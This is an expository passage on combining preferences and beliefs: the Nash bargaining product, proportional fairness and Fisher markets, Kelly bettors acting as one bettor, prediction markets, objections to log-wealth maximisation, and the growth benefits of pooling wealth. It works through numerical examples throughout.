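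The answer is unique if we also require everyone to end up with the same utility. We can set that common level to 1. Since the utilitarian approves of the agreed option, no option has an average utility above 1. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so no option has an average log utility above 0. The agreed option reaches 0, so it is the Nash point.

On any fixed scale, the Nash point for two people lies between the utilitarian's choice and the egalitarian's, just as 5 units for Ana lies between 0 and 7.5. Rachmilevitch shows that this can fail for three people. Suppose Cara joins the division and values each unit at 6. Maximizing the sum gives her everything, and equalizing utility gives Ben 2.2 units, but maximizing the product gives each person 3.3, so Ben gets more than under either other rule. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*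 gives a similar result for a condition on what happens when new options appear: if the total utility falls, the lowest utility must rise, and vice versa. For two people, only the Nash solution satisfies this condition and a set of standard axioms, but no rule satisfies them all for three or more.

Garrabrant's argument is unlikely to persuade a committed utilitarian. We chose the scales to produce agreement, and someone who already knows that Ben wants the units three times as much as Ana has no reason to adopt those scales. Garrabrant recommends the product mainly as a default for people who have no principled way of comparing utilities, though he adds that they might prefer it for its fairness even if they had one.

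### Where to put the zero

All these arguments take the zero points as given, and the product is as sensitive to them as the sum is to units. Suppose Ana gets 2 units if the talks fail. Her gain from the deal is now x − 2, and the product (x − 2) × 3(10 − x) peaks at x = 6. She gets those 2 units plus half of the other 8. Each extra unit she would get if the talks failed adds half a unit to what she gets in the deal.

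Multiplying utilities is reasonable if we want an agreement that people will sign. The sum is still largest when Ben gets everything, and Ana would reject that. Multiplying is more doubtful as a standard of fairness, because the deal preserves half of any advantage that people bring to the negotiation, however they got it.

Nakamura and Kaneko instead measure utilities from the worst possible outcome. But then an outcome that nobody would choose can determine the result. Suppose the worst outcome is a disaster that lowers each person's utility by 100, which for Ana is like losing 100 units and for Ben like losing 33. The product becomes (100 + x)(130 − 3x), which is largest when x is 0, so Ben gets all ten units. Far above zero the logarithm's curve is almost straight, so maximising the product gives much the same result as maximising a weighted sum. Measuring from the disaster gives the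 two utilities a common unit, because it treats Ana's loss of 100 units and Ben's loss of 33 as equal.

Threats make the choice harder. Nash originally assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without their consent. If Ben can credibly threaten to destroy Ana's 2 units, her fallback drops to zero and the split returns to 5 each, so the threat gains him a unit even if he never carries it out. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) extended the theory to general two-person games. It handles threats by having the players first commit to what they will do if talks fail and then bargain from there, so a player can get a better deal by being able to hurt the other.

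A group that doesn't want to reward threats could set each person's zero point at what they would have if everyone left each other alone. Garrabrant suggests that a better understanding of the boundaries between agents might determine the zero points, and wants the zero points to describe an achievable default world. Either way, someone has to judge what Ana was entitled to before the bargaining began.

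The product also fails when somebody can't gain. If Cara has no use for the good, her gain is zero under every split, so every product is zero and the rule can't rank the splits. We can fix this by leaving her out of the multiplication and checking only that she doesn't lose. Two losses are also a problem because they multiply to a positive number, as when gains of −2 and −3 give 6, so the group must first exclude any option that gives someone a negative gain.

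That exclusion can strongly favor the status quo. If Ana already owns all ten units and measures her gains from there, the only permissible split leaves Ben with nothing. Nash avoided such cases by considering only situations in which both people could gain. A single indivisible prize still qualifies, because tossing a coin for it gives both people an expected gain. *Nash social welfare orderings* classifies the scale-independent rankings that cover negative as well as positive utilities.

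In *Bentham or Nash?*, Ng (1981) objects that when someone's utility is just above zero, a barely perceptible change for them can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, raising Ana's utility from 0.001 to 0.002 while cutting Ben's from 1,000 to 501 increases the product. Any option that gives everyone a positive utility, however small, also beats one that leaves Ana at exactly zero, so she has a veto. Reducing her weight lessens the effect near zero, but she keeps the veto as long as her weight is positive.

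In bargaining, Ana really can veto a deal that gives her nothing, and she has no reason to sign it. For a joint objective, a defender of the product has to reply that Ng is comparing the two people's utilities. Elokda and colleagues argue along these lines that Nash welfare doesn't trade fairness off against efficiency, because a trade-off would presuppose a common scale. Without one, we can say only that Ana's utility doubled and Ben's fell by half, not that her gain was tiny or his loss enormous. But Ng thinks we can compare people, for instance by counting the smallest changes in welfare that each can perceive, and anyone who agrees has good reason to reject the product.

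### Proportional fairness and budgets

An allocation is proportionally fair if, for a switch to any other allocation, the percentage changes in people's utilities add up to zero or less. The equal-utility split isn't proportionally fair, because taking 2.5 units from Ana's 7.5 and giving them to Ben would lower her utility by 33 percent and raise his by 100 percent. When each has 5 units, any transfer lowers one person's utility by the same percentage that it raises the other's, so that split is proportionally fair. In general, the proportionally fair allocation is the one that maximises Nash welfare. Garrabrant's proof shows why, since the differences dᵢ are proportional changes when everyone's utility is 1. If people have unequal weights, we weight their percentage changes before adding them.

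The idea is familiar from computer networks, where Frank Kelly (not the John Kelly of the betting rule) and colleagues studied it in 1998. Suppose two links each carry one unit of traffic. One user's data has to cross both links, and two other users need one link each. Total traffic is highest if the long-distance user gets nothing and the others get 1 each. Equal treatment gives everyone 1/2. If the long-distance user gets x, the others get 1 − x each, and the sum of the logs of their rates, log x + 2 log(1 − x), peaks at x = 1/3. The proportionally fair allocation therefore gives the long-distance user 1/3 and the others 2/3 each. The long-distance user gets less because each unit of that user's traffic uses capacity on both links.

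Proportional fairness also has a market reading, in which the weights are budgets. In a Fisher market, each buyer arrives with a fixed sum of money that has no use outside the market. In equilibrium, the prices are such that everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and every good with a price sells out. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, discuss a result of Eisenberg and Gale for buyers whose utility is proportional to the amount of each good they get. The equilibrium allocation is the one that maximises

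B₁ log u₁ + … + Bₙ log uₙ,

where Bᵢ is buyer i's budget.

Suppose there are ten apples and ten pears. Ana values an apple at 2 and a pear at 1, while Ben values each at 1. If each has $10, both fruits sell for $1, and Ana buys all the apples and Ben buys all the pears. If Ben has $20 instead, both prices rise to $1.50. Ana can afford only 6⅔ apples, and Ben buys the rest along with all the pears. We get the same result by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, with twice the weight on Ben's. If Ana gets x apples and Ben gets everything else, this sum is log(2x) + 2 log(20 − x), which is largest at x = 6⅔.

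The market also makes scale invariance easier to accept. If Ben's enthusiasm for all fruit doubles, he still buys exactly the same things, because his budget and his relative preferences haven't changed.

Elokda and colleagues propose applying this to public resources without using money. In their main example, drivers bid for a motorway's fast lanes with "karma" tokens that they can't buy or sell. The winners hand over tokens, which the system redistributes among all users at the end of each day. Drivers who exaggerate their urgency today will have fewer tokens tomorrow, while someone who is seldom in a hurry can save tokens for the days when they are. Elokda and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the equilibrium maximises the Nash welfare of people's long-run average rewards.

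Goods that can't be split are harder to allocate. Cole and colleagues analyse an algorithm that allocates such goods and guarantees at least half of the highest possible geometric mean of utilities. For n people, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of their utilities.

If Ana and Ben can pay each other, the best division of the ten units changes as well. Suppose a unit is worth $1 to her and $3 to him. They do best if Ben takes all ten, worth $30 to him, and pays Ana $15. Compared with taking five units each, Ana is $10 better off and Ben is no worse off. Nash noted that when bargainers can use money, and its value to each of them is roughly proportional to the amount, the solution maximises the total profit and splits it equally. A commenter on the online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* questions whether an equal split is fair here, because it gives Ben no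 credit for getting more out of each unit.

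## How a group of Kelly bettors acts as one bettor

Kelly betting also maximises a logarithm, but of one bettor's wealth, so it doesn't balance the interests of different people. It is still relevant to the question of who counts as one agent. If the odds are fair, a group of Kelly bettors with different opinions makes the same net bet as a single Kelly bettor who holds all their money and whose beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. A bookmaker who saw only the net bet couldn't tell how many people had placed it.

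### Three bettors and a coin

Garrabrant illustrates this with three people and a coin. Ana again has $100 and thinks heads is 60 percent likely. Suppose Ben also has $100 but thinks heads is only 10 percent likely. Cara has $200 and thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right, so she puts the chance of heads at 35 percent. A bookmaker offers all three even odds on either side.

At even odds, a Kelly bettor stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth, where p is the probability they assign to the side they favour. The coin lands heads on the first toss, and the bettors all bet again.

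| | Ana | Ben | Ana and Ben combined | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| First bet | $20 on heads | $80 on tails | $60 on tails | $60 on tails |
| Wealth after heads | $120 | $20 | $140 | $140 |
| Second bet | $24 on heads | $16 on tails | $8 on heads | $8 on heads |

Cara switches sides because the first flip landed heads, which was six times as likely if Ana was right as if Ben was. She now gives Ana's opinion a probability of 6/7 and Ben's 1/7. That raises her estimate for heads to about 53 percent, so with $140 her Kelly bet is exactly $8 on heads. If the first flip had landed tails, she and the pair would each have had $260 and would have bet $128 on tails. The match requires Cara to remember where her 35 percent came from. If she had treated it as a fixed belief, she would have bet $42 on tails the second time.

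People who stake everything on the side they think is more likely don't match in this way. Ana would put $100 on heads and Ben $100 on tails, which cancel out, while Cara would put $200 on tails. Garrabrant compares this kind of betting to majority voting, where it matters who is in which bloc, and Kelly betting to proportional representation.

The proportions are easier to see if we write each Kelly bet as two bets. Ana puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, in line with her probabilities. At even odds, the $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, which leaves her usual $20 on heads. Ben puts $10 on heads and $90 on tails, so together they have $70 on heads and $130 on tails. Cara divides her $200 in the ratio 35 to 65, which gives the same two amounts.

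### Why the bets add up

The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes and any fair odds. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if outcome s happens costs m(s). The odds are fair if a full set of tickets, one for each outcome, costs exactly $1, so that nobody takes a cut. A bettor with wealth w and probabilities p(s) spends a(s) on tickets for outcome s, and ends up with a(s)/m(s) if s happens. The bettor's expected log wealth is the sum, over all outcomes, of

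p(s) log a(s) − p(s) log m(s).

The prices appear only in the second term, which the bettor can't affect. At the maximum, moving a dollar from one outcome to another makes no difference, so p(s)/a(s) is the same for every outcome, and therefore a(s) = w·p(s). A Kelly bettor divides their money in proportion to their own probabilities, whatever the prices. Kelly found this in 1956, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives the same rule for betting on yes-or-no questions. If s happens, the bettor's final wealth is

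w·p(s)/m(s).

Now add up the final wealth of n bettors who face the same prices:

[w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s)]/m(s) = W·P(s)/m(s).

Here W is their total wealth and P(s) is the linear pool of their probabilities, meaning the average weighted by wealth. The right-hand side is the final wealth of one Kelly bettor who has W dollars and believes P. We can merge Ana with Ben and then merge the pair with Cara, or merge all three at once, and the pool is the same. Kelly betting in a fair market is therefore partition-robust. The addition determines a merged bettor's budget and beliefs, so nobody has to decide how much weight it deserves.

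The match also lasts from one round to the next. After outcome s, bettor i's share of the total is

wᵢpᵢ(s)/[W·P(s)].

This has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. If we read wᵢ/W as the initial probability that bettor i is right, the new share is the revised probability. When Ana's share of the pair's money rose from a half to 6/7, Cara's confidence in Ana rose by the same amount.

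This combines opinions rather than goals. Ana and Ben disagree about the coin, but both want money, and only their total matches that of a single bettor. After one toss Ben holds $20 of the pair's $140, and he may not care that the pair bets coherently. They also keep separate accounts, unlike a group that shares its gains and losses.

### Markets made of Kelly bettors

Ana and Ben can also bet with each other instead of a bookmaker. Their combined wealth then stays at $200 whatever happens, so W·P(s)/m(s) = W, and the price m(s) equals P(s). A heads ticket costs 35 cents. Ana ends up with about $171 after heads and $62 after tails, and Ben has the rest. Cara's probabilities match the prices, so she has no reason to bet.

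This is the central theorem of *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012), which assumes that traders take the price as given and don't treat it as a clue to what others know. Economists had derived the pricing formula earlier, and *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes it as a justification for reading market prices as probabilities. But the same paper cites Charles Manski's result that if traders care only about expected money, the price only partly reveals their average belief. Ana would then spend her whole $100 on heads tickets and Ben his on tails tickets, which makes the price 50 cents. It would still be 50 cents if Ben's estimate for heads rose from 10 percent to 40.

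In a Kelly market, people's confidence matters as well as which side they are on. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) proves that if traders have equal wealth and each trader's confidence matches their chance of being right, the market favours the same side as a vote weighted in proportion to how far each trader's chance of being right exceeds 50 percent. For example, someone who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs two opponents who are each right 60 percent of the time.

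Beygelzimer and colleagues also ask how the market's forecasts compare with those of its best trader. They score a forecaster by log loss, which adds up log(1/q) over the rounds, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Each round multiplies trader i's share of the wealth by the trader's q divided by the market's. If the trader starts with a share wᵢ and the total losses are Lᵢ for the trader and L for the market, the final share is wᵢ·exp(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so

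L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

With 100 equally rich traders, the last term is about 4.6, however many rounds they play. A forecaster who always answered "50 percent" would reach that loss in seven rounds. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent picks to make the market predict badly. But the bound only compares the market with its own traders. If they all think heads is less than 20 percent likely, the price can never rise above 20 cents.

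In simulations, 100 traders started with equal wealth and random opinions about the probability of a repeated event, which was actually one half. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, although no trader changed their opinion. In a run where the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who put the probability at about two-thirds. The distribution of wealth across opinions matched the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for someone who starts with no idea of the probability.

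*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses such a market to grade forecasts that change during an event, such as a team's chance of winning a game in progress. The rival models bet against each other, and their bankrolls measure their credibility. A model may have open bets when it revises its forecast, but the formula for final wealth still works if w is the current market value of the model's position. Beuoy simulated 110 pairings of a correct model with an incorrect one. After one game, bankrolls were the better guide to which model was correct in 50 pairings, and conventional average scores were better in 46. After five games, with bankrolls carried over, bankrolls were better in 98 pairings and average scores in 11.

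### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many gamblers find full Kelly stakes too volatile and bet a fixed fraction of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets a fraction λ of the Kelly stake acts like a full Kelly bettor whose probability is

λp + (1 − λ)m,

a compromise between their own opinion and the market's. If Ana bets half the Kelly stake on her coin, she puts $10 on heads, as a full Kelly bettor would who thought heads 55 percent likely. Garrabrant explains this by splitting Ana in two. Half her money follows her opinion, and the other half belongs to someone who accepts the market's odds and so doesn't bet.

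If everyone bets half the Kelly amount, Ana and Ben's net bet matches Cara's on the first toss but not on the second. On the first toss, both are $30 on tails. After it lands heads, Ana and Ben together have $170, as does Cara. Ana then bets $11 on heads and Ben bets $24 on tails, for a net bet of $13 on tails. But Cara, who has revised her beliefs by Bayes' rule, bets about $5 on heads. A reply in the discussion below *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, an essay by the decision theorist Abram Demski, explains that when everyone bets less, winners gain less and losers lose less, so wealth shifts too slowly to match Bayes' rule.

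When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated traders who bet a fifth of the Kelly stake, the price stayed volatile and depended more on recent results than on older ones, as though each round's evidence counted 4 percent less with every later round. This is a flaw if the true probability is constant, but it might help if the probability drifts.

Ana could be cautious and still preserve the match if she permanently set aside $50 and made full Kelly bets with the other $50. She would never lose more than half her starting wealth, and if she kept winning, she would bet a growing fraction of her total wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues recommend a method of this kind, in which a trader treats their own opinion and the market's as two experts and shifts weight towards whichever does better.

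### When the bookmaker takes a cut

So far the odds have been fair. Suppose instead that a winning dollar earns only 95 cents on either side. Under the Kelly formula, Ana then stakes $17.89 on heads and Ben stakes $79.47 on tails, for a net stake of $61.58 on tails. A merged bettor with $200 and a belief of 35 percent in heads stakes $56.32 on tails, so the bets no longer match.

The pair also wastes money by betting against each other. Ana's $17.89 on heads offsets $17.89 of Ben's stake on tails, and the bookmaker keeps 5 percent of that amount, or 89 cents, whichever way the coin lands.

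They can avoid this by betting with each other first. Ben moves $23.16 of his bet to Ana, who offers him the bookmaker's terms and so risks $22.00 against it. Ben is as well off as before. Ana now stands to win more than a dollar for every dollar she risks, so she bets more than she did with the bookmaker. Ben takes the remaining $56.32 to the bookmaker, which is the merged bettor's stake.

To see that this is no coincidence, let Ana and Ben trade tickets at prices m(heads) and m(tails) that add up to $1. A dollar staked with the bookmaker on tails loses $1 after heads and gains 95 cents after tails. At the internal prices it is worth

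0.95 × m(tails) − m(heads).

If this were positive, both bettors would want more of the bet, and if it were negative, neither would take any. They do take some, so it must be zero, which means a tails ticket costs about 51.3 cents and a heads ticket about 48.7 cents. Because these prices are fair, each bettor ends up with w·p(s)/m(s), and the pair together has W·P(s)/m(s), which is $143.68 after heads and $253.50 after tails.

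A merged bettor can't improve on that. At these prices every bet the bookmaker offers is worth zero or less, so the merged bettor can't reach a position worth more than W. Among positions worth W, the Kelly bettor prefers W·P(s)/m(s), which the pair has already reached. The argument works for any odds, provided they don't depend on the size of the bet and trade within the group is free. If Ana and Ben can't trade with each other, or must pay a fee to do so, it matters whether they bet as two agents or as one.

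### Other attitudes to risk

Kelly betting isn't the only rule that lets a group act as one bettor. Suppose Ana and Ben have exponential utility, meaning that the utility of x dollars is −exp(−x/t), where t is the bettor's tolerance for risk. Someone with this utility stakes the same number of dollars however rich they are. At fair prices their final wealth is

t log[p(s)/m(s)] + a constant.

When we add up everyone's stakes, their tolerances add, and their probabilities combine as a geometric mean weighted by each person's share of the total tolerance. Rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one gives a logarithmic pool. If Ana and Ben each have a tolerance of $50, she stakes $10.14 on heads at even odds and he stakes $54.93 on tails. One bettor with a tolerance of $100 who thinks heads is 29 percent likely would stake the difference, $44.79, on tails.

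So a group that only wants its bets to be independent of how its members are grouped could use either rule. But wealth doesn't affect the exponential bettors' pool, so Ana gains no influence by being right, and the group doesn't learn from the coin.

With most other utility functions, no single bettor matches the group at every price. Suppose Ana and Ben value money by its square root. At even odds, they bet like one square-root bettor who thinks tails 58 percent likely. But if a heads ticket costs 35 cents, they bet like one who thinks tails 62 percent likely, so no single belief describes them. Norman (2026), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, reviews how economists have dealt with this "aggregation bias". Logarithmic utility avoids it, and so does exponential utility in markets that last a single period. For other preferences, economists have had to adjust something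 else about the economy, such as its total resources. Norman shows that a single representative can still stand in for the group if it is averse to ambiguity, meaning it considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable one.

### Possible selves as stakeholders

Garrabrant uses the same arithmetic to argue that one person should bet by the Kelly rule. Before the toss there are two possible future Anas, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Each has a stake in Ana's decision in proportion to how likely she is to exist, so heads-Ana controls $60 and tails-Ana controls $40. Each bets her share on the outcome she would see, which again makes a net bet of $20 on heads. Betting all $100 on heads would make more money on average, but only by taking tails-Ana's $40.

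With a 5 percent cut, the two selves face the same problem as Ana and Ben. If they bet separately, heads-Ana ends up with $117 and tails-Ana with $78, and part of their money goes on bets that cancel. Garrabrant has them reach a Nash bargain instead. Each self's utility is the number of dollars she ends up with, the zero point is having no money, and the weights are the probabilities. Ana then maximises

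0.6 × log(wealth after heads) + 0.4 × log(wealth after tails),

which is her expected log wealth. She stakes $17.89, heads-Ana still gets $117, and tails-Ana gets $82.11. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an online essay that reworks Garrabrant's ideas, describes the bargain as a payment: the self who favours the likelier outcome compensates the other for not betting. This leads directly to Kelly's formula, p − (1 − p)/b.

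Weighting the selves by probability also keeps the stake the same however we divide them. For example, we could split heads-Ana into one self who sees heads in the rain and one who sees heads in the sun, each with a weight of 0.3. If all the selves had equal weights, this split would give heads more influence. Demski mentions probability weighting as an option in *Geometric UDT*, where rival hypotheses about what people value are treated as parties bargaining over a policy. There, it makes the result depend less on how we divide up the hypotheses. The stake still depends on the zero point, as in any Nash bargain. If both selves were entitled to at least $50, Ana would stake only $10 at even odds.

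Garrabrant compares maximising expected money to feeding a utility monster. Someone who stakes everything on every toss gives all their wealth to the one future self who never loses. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because Ben is a different person from Ana and can complain if the group sacrifices him for her benefit, whereas Tails-Ana is Ana herself. Ana can decide how much she minds ending up poor, and in standard decision theory her utility function represents this.

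### Whether Kelly betting requires logarithmic utility

In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Demski defends the standard theory's view that the main sensible justification for Kelly betting is having utility that is logarithmic in wealth. Demski is responding to a popular argument, defended in *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, that the rule makes sense because we bet repeatedly and our gains and losses compound.

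Suppose Ana tosses her coin ten times. If she stakes everything each time, she will almost certainly end with nothing, like the gambler in Ferguson's example, but her average result is still higher than with Kelly betting, at $619 against $148. When the tosses are independent, she maximises expected money over all ten by maximising it on each one. Demski argues that anyone who finds this plan crazy doesn't value money in proportion to its amount, and would have no reason to stake everything on a single toss either.

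Defenders of the repetition argument reply that Kelly betting does best in typical cases. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* lists several such properties: the rule gives the fastest long-run growth, it reaches a distant target soonest, and no rival strategy beats it more than half the time. Demski accepts that such results are interesting but answers that expected utility theory is about averages, not typical cases. A rule based only on the median outcome would give no weight to a 49 percent chance of disaster.

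Demski had hoped that a long series of bets would lead almost any cautious person to act as if their utility were logarithmic. A result by the economist Jan Mossin rules this out. Someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth should stake 38 percent of that wealth on Ana's coin, rather than 20 percent, whether one toss remains or a thousand. *A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly* responds to Demski with a version of the long-run argument that doesn't assume logarithmic utility. But the argument depends on taking two limits in a particular order, and the text notes that the reverse order leads back to staking everything.

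Garrabrant's argument is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it applies to a single bet and treats each self's utility as proportional to money. The logarithm comes from being fair to the selves. In the standard theory, however, utility is whatever explains a person's choices between gambles, so anyone who always bets like Ana has logarithmic utility by definition. Sen and Harsanyi disagreed similarly over whether such utilities measure welfare. Garrabrant needs a measure of utility that doesn't come from choices between gambles, and by which a dollar is worth the same to a rich self as to a poor one.

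The two accounts do lead to different bets for someone who already has a separate reason to value money logarithmically. Under Demski's reasoning, that person makes ordinary Kelly bets. If they also bargain among their possible selves, they take the logarithm twice. With log(1 + wealth) as each self's utility, Ana would stake about $17 on her coin instead of $20. Garrabrant hesitates to take the logarithm twice, partly because the resulting bets no longer add up across a group.

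## The case for maximising the growth of pooled wealth

Kelly bettors in a market keep separate accounts, so Ben bears his own losses. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben put all their money into one pot, bet, and divide what is left equally before they bet again. An obvious joint objective is to maximise the growth rate of their pooled wealth. Supporters argue that anyone who bets for long enough should want the highest growth rate, and that sharing raises it, even for members who care only about themselves.

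### Why the fastest grower wins

Suppose Ana stakes the same fraction f of her wealth on every toss of her 60 percent coin. After n tosses, h of them heads, she has her starting money multiplied by

(1 + f)^h × (1 − f)^(n − h).

By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads approaches 60 percent, so in the long run the logarithm of her wealth rises by an average of 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f) per toss. A Kelly bettor chooses f to maximise this average. Kelly wrote that such a gambler will, with probability one, eventually "get ahead and stay ahead" of anyone who uses a different fraction.

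Kelly limited his argument for maximising growth to gamblers who can keep betting indefinitely and reinvest their winnings. If the game stops after a set number of bets, he wrote, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

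Kelly compared only gamblers who always bet the same fraction of their wealth. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), allowed the fraction to change from round to round. He proved that no strategy reaches a very distant wealth target in less expected time than maximising expected log wealth. He also showed that a gambler whose bets never settle close to this strategy falls behind it without limit.

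Growth rates alone could not have established the second result, as Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, explain. A fortune that stays at $1 and a fortune of exp(√n) dollars after n rounds both have a long-run growth rate of zero, although after 100 rounds the second is over $22,000. Breiman therefore compared the fortunes themselves. On average, a rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's is never more than 1. If a rival stakes 40 percent on Ana's coin while she stakes 20, the rival has 140/120 of her wealth after heads and 60/80 after tails, and

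0.6 × 140/120 + 0.4 × 60/80 = 1.

By this measure the rival does just as well. But if we divide Ana's wealth by the rival's instead, the average is about 1.05. Finkelstein and Whitley prove that this average exceeds 1 unless the two gamblers place the same bets.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics behind maximising mean log wealth but rejected the advice to do it. He argued against it in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971, reprinted 2011) and *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011). He conceded that someone who follows the advice will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars". He still preferred to act on his own tastes for risk, because the chance of finishing ahead doesn't measure how far ahead or behind one finishes.

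A bettor with square-root utility stakes 38 percent of their wealth on every toss of Ana's coin. A Kelly bettor has about an 82 percent chance of being ahead of them after 100 tosses, and a 99.9 percent chance after 1,000. But after 1,000 tosses, the average square root of wealth is about 108 times as high with the 38 percent stake as with the Kelly stake. Both advantages keep growing with more tosses, so a longer game doesn't bring the two rules closer to agreement.

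The high average comes from a few extraordinarily lucky runs. A stake of 38 percent is the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads 69 percent of the time, and the chance of that many heads in 1,000 tosses of Ana's coin is about one in a billion. More generally, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) prove in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that an investor whose utility is a power of wealth bets, over a long horizon, like a Kelly bettor who expects an untypical frequency of good and bad rounds. That frequency is better than the typical one if the investor is less cautious than a Kelly bettor, and worse if the investor is more cautious. Because the investor has already planned for a single frequency, they would not give up even a tiny part of the long-run growth rate for a perfect forecast of the actual frequency.

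Eden and colleagues take no position on whether it is reasonable to let such unlikely histories determine the choice. A gambler who thinks it isn't has a reason to side with Kelly, but that reason is a judgement about how to treat small probabilities, which does not follow from the theorems about the long run.

William Ziemba, a finance professor who has long recommended Kelly betting to investors, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016), he describes a simulation in which gamblers start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake. Out of 1,000 Kelly bettors, 166 ended with more than $100,000, but one ended with $18. Among gamblers who bet half as much, only one passed $100,000, and the lowest final total was $145. Kelly betting can also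 take a very long time to outperform other strategies. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that a moderate number of bets is enough when risk is low, but that speculative investments and many business ventures need far more.

### How sharing raises the growth rate

For a group, there is a further argument. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, show that sharing can make everyone's wealth grow faster even if it adds nothing to anyone's expected wealth. They wrote mainly about living things and their biomass, but the same equations describe money. Their model repeats three steps:

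1. *Grow.* Each of N members starts the period with the same wealth, which changes by a random percentage. The average change is μ and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is σ. The members' luck is independent.
2. *Pool.* They put everything they now have into one pot.
3. *Share.* They divide the pot equally and start the next period.

To see why fluctuations slow growth, take a gain of σ followed by a loss of σ. Together they multiply wealth by (1 + σ)(1 − σ) = 1 − σ². Two periods of fluctuation therefore cost about σ², or σ²/2 each, and a member who doesn't share grows at the rate

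μ − σ²/2.

Sharing leaves the average change at μ but makes the fluctuations smaller. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the variance of their sum is only Nσ². Dividing the pot by N divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. Each member of the group therefore grows at the rate

μ − σ²/(2N).

As N increases, the growth rate of pooled wealth approaches μ. Expected wealth grows at rate μ whether or not people share, so someone who looks only at expected wealth would see no point in sharing.

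### One bet, three verdicts

The standard illustration is a coin toss that Peters, in *For to withhold is to perish*, uses to explain the model. Heads adds 50 percent to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40 percent. The expected gain is 5 percent per round, but one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, in either order. A lone player's growth rate is

½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6 = −0.053.

If Ana and Ben each toss a coin and share, the pot grows by 50 percent when both win, grows by 5 percent when only one wins and shrinks by 40 percent when both lose. The growth rate is

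¼ log 1.5 + ½ log 1.05 + ¼ log 0.6 = −0.002.

The same calculation for larger groups, along with Peters and Adamou's formula for μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.45, gives:

| Players sharing | Growth per round | μ − σ²/(2N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053 | −0.051 |
| 2 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 3 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| 4 | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| No limit | +0.049 | +0.050 |

One player should refuse the bet, and so should two who share, but three who share should accept it. Maximising pooled growth is therefore not partition-robust. Four friends should all take the bet if they count as one group but refuse it if they count as two pairs, even though the friends and their coins are the same.

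Grouping made no difference for Kelly bettors in a fair market because everyone could bet on the same outcomes, but here each person has access only to their own coin until they join a pot. If the four friends could buy shares in each other's coins, each could hold a quarter of every coin and grow at 0.024 with a separate account. Growth depends on the number of independent coins behind the money, so one rich person with four coins would do as well as four people who share.

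Part of the disagreement comes from the bet being all or nothing. If Ana could choose how much of her wealth to put into the bet, she would put in a quarter, and her wealth would grow at 0.006 per round. Two people who share would put in about half of theirs, and it would grow at 0.012. Everyone would then take some of the bet, but the right amount would still depend on the size of the group.

Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, studied this combination of sharing and Kelly betting a decade before Peters and Adamou's paper. With a coin that wins 55 percent of the time at even odds, a lone gambler's wealth shrinks in the long run if they stake more than about 20 percent of it on each toss. When about ten gamblers pool their wealth, the pot grows at almost any stake below 100 percent. Yaari and Solomon see this as protection against misjudging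 the odds, since a group can survive a stake that would ruin one person.

### Unequal members and shared luck

Real members differ in skill. Peters and Adamou show that a mixed group grows at the average of the rates its members would achieve by sharing with N − 1 people just like themselves. Suppose Ana's average gain is 10 percent with a standard deviation of 40 percent, and Ben's is 6 percent with a standard deviation of 50 percent. Alone, Ana grows at 0.02 and Ben shrinks at 0.065. Together they grow at

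½ × [(0.10 − 0.04) + (0.06 − 0.0625)] = 0.029,

so Ana does better by sharing with a partner whose wealth would otherwise dwindle. There is a limit to this. If Ben's average gain were only 4 percent, the pair would grow at 0.019 and Ana would be better off alone. The objective therefore gives a group a reason to turn some people away, however badly they need help.

Sharing also works less well when members have good and bad luck at the same time. If the correlation between any two members' luck is ρ, the growth rate becomes

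μ − σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/(2N).

With perfect correlation, ρ = 1, the group's wealth grows no faster than one person's. With a lower correlation, pooling still helps, but the growth rate can't exceed μ − σ²ρ/2, no matter how many members join. By this formula, a group of any size taking the 50/40 bet can't grow its wealth if the correlation is above about one half.

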